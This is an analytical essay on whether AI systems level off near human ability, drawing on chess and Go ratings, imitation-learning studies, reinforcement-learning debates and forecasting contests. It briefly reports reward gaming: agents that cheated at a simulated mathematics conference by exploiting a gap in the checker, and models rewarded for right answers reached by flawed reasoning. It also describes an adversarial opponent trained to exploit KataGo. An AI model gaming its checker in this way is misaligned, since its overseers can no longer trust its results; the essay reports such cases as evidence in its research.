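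Thinking time offers a way to compare chess programs with humans without a rating scale. Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or 0.18 seconds for a move on which the champion spends three minutes. The estimate does not come from a match, and the developers have since released much stronger versions.

Nobody knows how far such programs are from perfect chess. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ positions, about the square of the number in draughts, which is too many to solve it by the method used for draughts. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of seminar notes, estimates the gap indirectly. It defines a player as "top-class" if it would score at least 25 per cent against every possible opponent, including a perfect one. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 25 per cent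 is about 200 points weaker than the opponent. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be more than about 200 points above it, which puts the rating of perfect play somewhere between 3,500 and 4,000.

The premise is plausible, according to the notes, but nobody has shown it to be true. If it is true, little room for improvement remains. Stockfish's developers report gains of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, and up to 44 for version 19 over version 18. If those gains can be added together, they have already used up to 90 of the 200 points. Frederic Friedel also expects a limit, writing in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that no person or program will ever go much beyond 4,000.

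A second method in the University at Buffalo notes shows how a measuring tool can create a false ceiling. The method compares players' moves with those a chess program recommends, fits a line to the fall in average error as ratings rise, and extends that line to zero error. One line reached zero at 3,193, well below the ratings of the best programs. But the program used to judge the moves had a strength of only about 3,100 to 3,200 in the mode used. It could not detect play much better than its own, so according to the notes, any estimate above 3,100 needs great caution.

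In Go, programs passed the best human players later, then pulled ahead of them very quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). That score corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points.

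DeepMind's own account, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017), describes a still larger gap between AlphaGo Zero and the program that beat Lee. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat that program 100–0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the earlier program.

Those ratings give a minimum for Go's headroom, because perfect play must be at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero. If Lee was no stronger than the program that beat him, he was at least 1,446 points below the ceiling on DeepMind's scale. The figure is rough because it comes mostly from games between related programs, which can exaggerate differences in strength. There is no comparable maximum, because nobody has solved Go on the full board. A program that is still improving shows only that the ceiling is higher than its current strength.

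The room for improvement above the best human players may have been a few dozen rating points in draughts, 600 to 1,100 in chess, and more than 1,400 in Go. These figures come from different scales, but the differences are too large to be due to measurement alone. Programs reached human level in chess and draughts by very similar methods, but had much more room to improve beyond it in chess. We therefore cannot tell how much further a system can improve just from knowing that it has matched the best people at something.

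The human level of play can also rise. The essayist Henrik Karlsson describes professional Go players improving after Leela Zero, a free Go program, let them study a machine's reasoning. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* by tuesdaybornwhale discusses a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that also found better human decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Centuries of professional competition had not brought players to the limit of human ability, let alone to perfect play.

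### Weaknesses that ratings do not show

A program with a very high rating can still be weak in some positions. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the opponent easily.

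Its main trick was to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups. The opponent then surrounded the ring from outside, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save its stones. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the trained opponent, and the trained opponent beats KataGo. The Elo model assumes that such rock-paper-scissors patterns don't occur. KataGo also fails the seminar's test for a top-class player, because it scored far below 25 per cent against at least one opponent. Nobody has found such a severe weakness in Stockfish, and chess programs search more moves ahead, but the Go result is a good reason not to take the premise about Stockfish for granted.

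KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and the other used a different type of neural network. The defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers still beat all three systems, mostly with variations on the ring.

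A single system can therefore be above human level in some parts of a task and below it in others. KataGo's ordinary play is far above human level, but it handled certain rings of stones worse than a competent amateur would. This weakness almost never comes up in a friendly game, though a rival with time to prepare can steer every game towards it.

### How long machines took to pass people

AI Impacts estimated how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human players. The histories already mentioned include its estimates for chess and Go. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) cover two more games. StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time.

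| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best players | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 |

The early dates are uncertain. The chess figure relies on an unsourced rating of 800 for a 1957 program. For the end date, AI Impacts uses 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human's, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match. Still, the human range in these games was wide, and no reasonable correction would reduce the time machines took to cross it from decades to months.

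The range of human skill is wide partly because it runs from novices to champions. Much of that gap comes from practice, so the gap between two people who have both trained seriously for years would be much smaller, and a program might cross it quickly. How fast programs cross the human range also depends on the task. Computers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at recognising the contents of photographs, according to AI Impacts (2020).

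Chess has enough data to test the claim, often made by people who expect a high plateau, that AI has never slowed down on reaching human level. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the leading program on the Swedish list a rating of 1,631 in 1984. AI Impacts puts the top rating at 2,902 in 2006, when it passed the best human rating, and at 3,558 in July 2020. The top rating therefore rose by about 58 points a year in the 22 years before it passed the best human and about 47 a year in the 14 years after. From 2020 to May 2023 it rose by about 18 points a year, though the 2023 rating came from only 297 games.

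rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, which uses a different list, shows no lasting slowdown. The best program running on a single processor rose from 2,921 in 2006 to 3,506 in 2021. It gained 206 points in the first five years, 174 in the next five and 205 in the last five. Neither list shows a stall at human level, although progress on the Swedish list was somewhat slower after 2006 than before and much slower after 2020.

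This steady rise took more and more computation. In Jones's experiment, each additional 500 points took ten times as much, and chess programmers had faster computers every year as well as better methods. If computers had stopped getting faster in 2006, chess programs might well have levelled off closer to human level, even though hundreds of points of further improvement were possible.

Draughts is a counterexample to the general claim. Programs went from Tinsley's level to perfect play in 13 years, and they can now at best draw against a perfect opponent. AI Impacts points out that they could still get better at beating weaker players, because a strategy that never loses does not necessarily set difficult traps. But measured by results against the best opponents, their progress ended only slightly above the best human.

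Citing games that machines have won also introduces selection bias, because it leaves out any task on which AI stalled before surpassing people. The games are good evidence that human level is no special barrier to a program with a clear target and growing resources, but they don't show how many other tasks have those advantages.

### What games leave out

Chess, Go and Hex have exact rules, so a computer can simulate them perfectly. A program can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with an undisputed result. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had to learn how moves change the board, but it still practised in an exact copy of the game. There is no exact simulation of a human cell, so an AI that learned from an inaccurate one could become very good at the simulation and remain mediocre at biology.

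StarCraft is somewhat closer to ordinary life because players can't see most of what their opponents are doing and don't take turns. AlphaStar, another DeepMind system, beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 in 2018. But Korzekwa notes that comparisons with people depend on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands. A program with ordinary judgement and very quick reactions could beat a better strategist. And in StarCraft, as in chess, the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

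Much important work has no such definition. A school principal has to decide how much to value exam results, children's happiness and teachers' workload, and people who agree on the facts may disagree about whether the school has improved. More practice against oneself doesn't settle that disagreement, and there is no perfect score to show how much room for improvement remains.

The delay before feedback differs even more. Jones's networks on the 9 × 9 board could learn from up to two billion sampled positions. A medical researcher who judges treatments by five-year survival, and waits for each result before designing the next trial, will see eight results in a 40-year career.

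## Whether systems trained on human work can exceed it

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so the quality of human play did not limit it, whereas language models start by learning to predict human writing. A system trained to reproduce human work seems unable to exceed it, which would put the first plateau near human level. This supposed limit is called the imitation ceiling.

There is a short proof of a simple version. Suppose k people answer the same questions equally often, and a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as they do. If Rᵢ is the average quality of person i's answers, the model's average quality is

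R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

A model that imitates many people performs at their average level, so it can't do better than the best of them and will usually do worse. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this result and then shows how a model can exceed this limit.

In a weaker version of the argument, machines can surpass people, but only slowly. Many teenagers learn calculus in a year, though some of the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century took decades to invent it. AI systems can likewise learn quickly from existing human work. Once they have absorbed what people already know, they will have to get new knowledge by experiment and trial, as people do, so their progress should slow at about that point.

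### Predicting a person who does not exist

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, rejected the claim that models trained to imitate people cannot surpass them in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He thought the model could extrapolate from ordinary people even if no such person exists, because predicting people's words well requires understanding the reality that led them to write those words.

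Predicting a text well can require more ability than its writer had. A scientist reports the result of an experiment after running it, but a model that predicts the result from the description of the method has to work it out. Similarly, someone who writes down the product of two long numbers has probably used a calculator, while the model has to predict the product without one. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore need some abilities that no human has.

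However, a model may have an ability without using it. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes, so the best continuation of a weak student's essay is more weak writing. Asking the model to write as a wiser person may not help much, since most descriptions of genius in the training text come from writers who were not geniuses. The most likely continuation may be an ordinary writer's idea of brilliance. Sutskever's argument makes it plausible that a model could learn more than its sources knew, but it doesn't show that the model would use this knowledge when asked.

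### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from the chess website Lichess, written out as text. The models learned to predict the next character, and never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Because they never saw ratings, nobody could test Sutskever's idea on them by asking for a stronger player's move. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, and two others from players rated up to 1300 and 1500. Lichess ratings work much like Elo ratings, and newcomers start at 1500.

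The researchers then changed how the models chose their moves. A language model gives each option a probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest one. If option i has probability pᵢ and the temperature is τ, the model chooses it with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts the humans it learned from would. If it gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it plays the first 66 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost always at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment.

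At the lowest temperature, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, so the first was nearly 500 points stronger than any player it had learned from. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions, probably ones where a weak player might blunder.

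The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, which fits this explanation. But the models were small and had to keep track of the board from text alone, so 1500 may also have been close to the highest rating they could reach.

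A rating of 1500 is also far below a good club player's. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond a human expert. Their result disproves the claim that an imitator can never beat its sources, but it doesn't show that an imitator of the best players would beat them.

### Why averaging works, and where it stops

Low temperature works because it amounts to a vote. The model's probabilities reflect how often its sources would choose each move, so the likeliest move is the one most of them would choose. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

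0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is right about 78 per cent of the time, although no judge is right more than 70 per cent of the time. With eleven such judges, the vote is right about 92 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that all the judges get a fifth of the questions wrong because they learned the same mistake. To be right 70 per cent of the time overall, each must be right 87.5 per cent of the time on the rest. Three judges then reach about 77 per cent by majority vote, and adding more judges can't raise this above 80 per cent. Shared error limits large groups of identical AI copies in the same way. If most doctors in 1800 believed that bleeding cured fevers, a model trained on their writing would recommend bleeding more consistently than any of them did.

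In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this effect and two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They simulated experts writing about a fictional world, so they knew exactly which facts each expert had right. In the first experiment, 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, but a model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. A vote can succeed even when each expert is usually wrong, because the right answers agree while the wrong ones are scattered over many alternatives.

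A model can also learn whom to follow on each subject. In another experiment, each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, and the model reached nearly perfect accuracy once there were enough experts. This works only if people write more about subjects they understand, which is probably true of cryptography but doubtful for diets or stock tips.

Finally, a model can combine facts that no single expert knew together. If one person knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, a model that learned from both might work out where the book's author was born. In Abreu and colleagues' test, a model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

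A system that did all this perfectly would know what the best specialist in every field knows, and would make fewer careless mistakes. No person has ever been able to do that, so even a strict imitator could level off well above any individual. But it would have nothing to copy on questions that no specialist can answer. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

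To discover new skills, a system has to try things its teachers did not. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that trains a system to copy an expert's demonstrations but also encourages it to explore unfamiliar situations. The system can outperform the expert, but only if seeking novelty also helps with the task. The method is therefore much better suited to a video game in which reaching new areas means progress than to surgery.

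### Learning by trial

Developers now train language models by trial as well as by imitation. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code to see whether it works. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person would have solved the problem the same way, so the proof of the imitation ceiling no longer applies.

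One common method, GRPO, gives each attempt in a group the score

A = (r − m) / s

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the group's average and s its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s about 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

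If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model learns nothing from them because none is better than the others. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in eight attempts only about 0.8 per cent of the time. Trial and error therefore works best on problems the model can already sometimes solve, which raises the suspicion that it only brings out abilities the model had already learned by imitation. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence of problems can take a model further.

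### The dispute over new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this suspicion by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

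Researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained "base" models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematical and scientific problems, a base model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version.

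For example, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 6 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both at least once, while the trained model still solves only the first.

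Yue and colleagues also found that models trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions the base models were already likely to produce. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models find such solutions more reliably but does not teach them fundamentally new ways to reason. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did add ability, but this method cannot extend the abilities of the strongest model because there is no stronger model to learn from.

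In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts lucky answers. In the American mathematics competition AIME, which both groups used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64 per cent of the time. Base models can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, though they don't guess at random.

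Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They used another AI model to judge the reasoning because there was too much for people to read. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model now stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. On two easier sets of problems the advantage was less clear, and on the set where Yue and colleagues had found the 9 per cent difference, training brought no improvement.

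Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same reversal in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. They also read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. But six is a small sample, and Wen and colleagues cite another group's programming results in which the trained model kept its lead. Wen and colleagues' own evidence depends on a fallible AI judge, and their main comparison covers only one trained model.

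The length of training might also matter. A third 2025 study, ProRL, trained models for longer and on more kinds of task. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss of ability as measured by pass@k. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the range of problems ProRL's models could solve kept growing for some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but levelled off for others.

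By 2026 researchers had begun to track individual problems instead of relying on averages. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during training, models became able to solve some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others that it could. As training went on, the losses offset more of the gains. When models learned only from the problems with the lowest success rates, they solved more problems in total than the base model on difficult tests.

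*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both sides' results. Training on a mixture of problems mostly improves a model on those it already handles well. Hard problems do more to extend the range of problems it can solve, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. This forgetting hides the gains in familiar fields such as school mathematics, but the gains show in unfamiliar fields, where the model has little to forget.

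Studies of what happens inside the models have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which studied how models represent errors in arithmetic, found that training changed the models' final outputs but not these internal representations. Both could be right, since they measured different things.

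Nguyen and colleagues still described the question as open in November 2026, but the evidence now favours a limited form of new ability. Training by trial and error can teach systems to solve some problems they previously could not, though standard methods do this inefficiently and often cause systems to lose other abilities. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models because the experiments are expensive. Genewein and colleagues report that in the largest systems, the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning, have begun to use at least as much computing power as the initial training on text. Results from small models may therefore understate what is possible.

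The difference between giving a model a new ability and drawing out one it already has is partly a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. A model that finds a proof once in a million attempts barely has the ability, and raising its success rate to one in two would make it far more useful. The recent AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems, if they are correct, are strong evidence that models are not strictly limited to imitating human work, because nobody had written those proofs for a model to copy.

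### Whether models can form new concepts

Genewein and colleagues describe a possible limit that they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from words and symbols that people have already used to divide the world into concepts. On this hypothesis, models can combine human concepts into something new, such as a proof, but cannot form fundamentally new concepts from raw experience. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, proposed the hypothesis. He argues that computation can't discover basic concepts without an agent that experiences the physical world and connects symbols to it.

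In a thought experiment, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it is highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. It would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, and would have to develop them along the way.

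A system trained only on text from before 1650 probably could not derive general relativity, but nobody in 1650 could have done so by reading every book in Europe either. Physicists needed more than 250 years, during which they built telescopes, measured the speed of light and noticed that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The thought experiment shows that old text is not enough, but not that a machine with the same instruments and time would fail where people succeeded.

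A fairer test would require only a single step. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1905, give it the measurements physicists had then, and see whether it came up with special relativity. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, provided no later text had slipped into the training data. Failure would be harder to interpret. Most physicists of the time didn't find special relativity either, and the model might fail simply because it was weak, since far less text survives from before 1905 than today's largest models learn from.

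Some systems have already discovered mathematical constructions and algorithms that were not in their training data. Genewein and colleagues mention two, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test selects the best ones. It is unclear whether any of these discoveries counts as a new *concept*, because people defined both the problems and how solutions were scored. Nobody has given a test that distinguishes a new concept from a clever combination of old ones, so the abstraction barrier is hard to confirm or refute.

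If the barrier exists, it could keep individual systems near human level. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such systems would outdo people only in speed and memory, though large groups of them might go much further. Getting past the barrier might require systems that learn directly from cameras and other sensors and test their ideas by acting in the world. Progress would then depend partly on how fast physical experiments can be run.

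### Who grades the answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Where a program can't do this, developers mostly rely on people or on other AI models. Suppose a model writes two plans for reforming a country's schools, both better than any expert could write. If the experts can't tell which is better, their choice is close to random, and the model learns little from it. Genewein and colleagues warn that progress could stall because there is no fast, reliable way to grade general ability above the human level, which they call the evaluation problem.

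Bad grading can also push a model in the wrong direction. Suppose the score a judge gives an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, that both follow a normal distribution around zero, and that they are independent. If the score is S, the expected quality is

S × v / (v + w)

where v is the variance of the quality and w is the variance of the error. If v and w are equal, half of the apparent advantage of a high-scoring answer is real. If the error varies nine times as much as the quality, only a tenth is real. As answers move beyond what the judge understands, w is likely to grow, and training increasingly rewards whatever the judge mistakes for quality.

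This happens even with automatic checking. When Wen and colleagues repeated one of the training runs, the model learned to answer almost all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The checker tested only the final answer, so it rewarded good and bad reasoning equally. The agents that cheated at the simulated mathematics conference, described earlier, exploited a similar gap between what the checker tested and what the organisers wanted.

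People can sometimes grade a system without matching its ability, however, because solutions are often easier to check than to find. A weak chess player can see who won, and a patient who knows nothing about chemistry can report that the pain has gone. Genewein and colleagues also suggest contests between AI systems, systems that set problems for one another, and open-ended goals such as scientific progress. They mention Paul Christiano's proposal to break a hard task into parts that weaker judges can handle. But contests show only which system is better at the contest, scientific progress gives feedback slowly, and not every task can be divided up. For example, every part of a national budget may look sensible even though the budget as a whole is bad.

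The evaluation problem is another reason to expect a lower plateau in subjects where experts disagree about what counts as a good answer than in formal mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that reasoning skills learned from checkable problems help models much less with general questions than with other checkable problems.

### Training on generated data

Imitation could also reach its limit because too little human writing is left to imitate. Genewein and colleagues say that models have been growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and cite an estimate that the supply could run out within this decade. AI systems can produce unlimited text, but the researchers also report evidence that repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output makes progress level off and can make the models worse.

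One reason is that rare facts disappear. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an unusual medical condition, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that a given set never mentions the condition is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Once a set omits it, no later model can learn about it from its training text. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain a vast number of rarer facts.

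This also explains why nobody can repeat the chess result indefinitely. At a very low temperature, the model nearly always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. The model gained strength by averaging out disagreement in its training games, but its own games contain almost none, so a second model trained on them would learn the same moves without getting much stronger.

Keeping the original human text in every training set prevents rare facts from vanishing altogether. It doesn't add anything new, though. To improve on the human text, developers have to select the better part of what a model generates. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of a set of hard questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

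(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

The next model can therefore learn from a set of answers of which 83 per cent are correct, though the model that wrote them was right only 20 per cent of the time. If the checker accepted right and wrong answers equally often, only 20 per cent of the accepted answers would be correct.

Genewein and colleagues compare this process to the way AlphaZero's network learned from its own search. They cite several successful attempts to train language models on selected or improved generated text, and add that simulations and conversations with users could supply more data. They expect a shortage of data to slow progress rather than stop it. That seems reasonable for mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked reliably. In fields without reliable checks, more generated text would mostly repeat what the model already gets right and wrong.

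## Comparisons with human experts on open-ended tasks

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit on both of these important tasks. Neither task has exact rules, as chess does, or a program that can grade an answer immediately. By late 2026, AI systems had competed against skilled people at forecasting and at several kinds of persuasion.

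### Why people might already be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. Modern people have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but can do far more, because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is another tool, and people can add whatever it can do to their own abilities.

They accept that machines win at chess because people are slow. But they think most work does not depend on fast calculation or quick reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. They therefore expect few real tasks to resemble chess. On many other tasks, they argue, trained people have already removed nearly all the error that can be removed, and most of what remains is irreducible.

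The essay allows for two minor human weaknesses. Forecasters are often badly calibrated, so events they call 70 per cent likely might happen only 60 per cent of the time, and persuaders run out of patience. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much of an AI's lead these weaknesses should excuse. They also don't quantify "meaningfully". A large lead would refute their prediction, but a narrow one could mean either that AI has reached a ceiling just above the best people or that it was still improving when it was measured.

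### Forecasting contests

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Its "dataset" questions come from statistics such as share prices. Scoring starts from the Brier score,

B = (p − o)²

where p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty and converts the result to an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, an uninformed guess earns 50 per cent and perfect foresight 100. The formula 100 × (1 − √B) gives both values.

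In July 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first on ForecastBench, at 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by the AI forecasting company Lightning Rod. Someone who always gave a 69.3 per cent chance to whatever then happened would earn the same score. Several AI systems were so close behind that the difference could be luck. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that if the leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind them 41 per cent of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 per cent. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

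The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. The institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024 and adjusts statistically for the change in questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss questions do better. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

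Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the betting odds. The institute had found that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none with enough resolved market questions to test had clearly beaten the price it was given. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. We would expect this result if AI capability levelled off near human ability, but it could also mean that a few hundred questions are too few to reveal a small advantage.

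*AI forecasting in 2026* points out a different weakness in earlier claims of parity. They relied on questions whose answers were already known, so later information could leak into the AI's research. One claim rested on a Brier score of 0.0934 for the AI against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better), but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities. Its unadjusted score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's.

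Live tournaments avoid both the leaks and the old baseline. Between January and April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", on 99 questions. It combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was

100 × ln(p/q)

where p is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and q is the probability the Pros gave it. The bots averaged −1.25. If the Pros had given the right answer 70 per cent, a score of −1.25 would mean that the bots gave it 69.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, or from about 67 to 72 per cent in the same example. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20.03, equivalent to only 57 per cent.

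The Pros won narrowly on average. They did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot, though the gaps were small enough for luck to affect the order. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and small groups of bots did better than that. Adding weaker bots made a group worse once it had about ten members.

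On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data-centre construction. They scored more points the closer their forecasts were to the right answer and the longer they stayed close. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the entries of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

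Finishing order doesn't show how large the lead was, and luck plays a large part in a contest of this size. In the spring tournament, even with 99 questions, the top Pro's average score had a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. The averages of first and tenth place were less than five points apart. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives about fifty questions for a typical Cup, which would raise the margin of error to about nine points. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best. I read the Cup and the spring tournament together as evidence that the best AI systems are roughly level with the best people on questions that resolve within a few months.

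### How much room is left in forecasting

AI might level off once it matches human experts, or it might keep improving. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 post by Scott Alexander, puts the chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond people at about 70 per cent. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of predictions of sports results and film takings, argues the other side. In that study, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sport and 6 per cent on films. Since traders with money at stake did only slightly better than the models, there may have been little room left for improvement.

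Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results unpredictable by using salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams. In the sports data, the best forecasts beat a flat guess of 50 per cent by 0.04 on the Brier score. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the Pros beat a flat guess by 0.13. A flat guess scores 0.25, so the Pros scored about 0.12, and no future forecaster can improve on their score by more than 0.12. The dispute is about how much of this remaining error is irreducible.

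Alexander guesses at the answer using a scale on which the average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and perfect foresight 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as Reeves's markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improved on them by as much as Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, claims to have improved on earlier superforecasters, it would reach 65. At 65, AI would be nearly as far above the professionals as they are above the average person. But both calculations assume that another improvement of that size is possible, which Reeves doubts.

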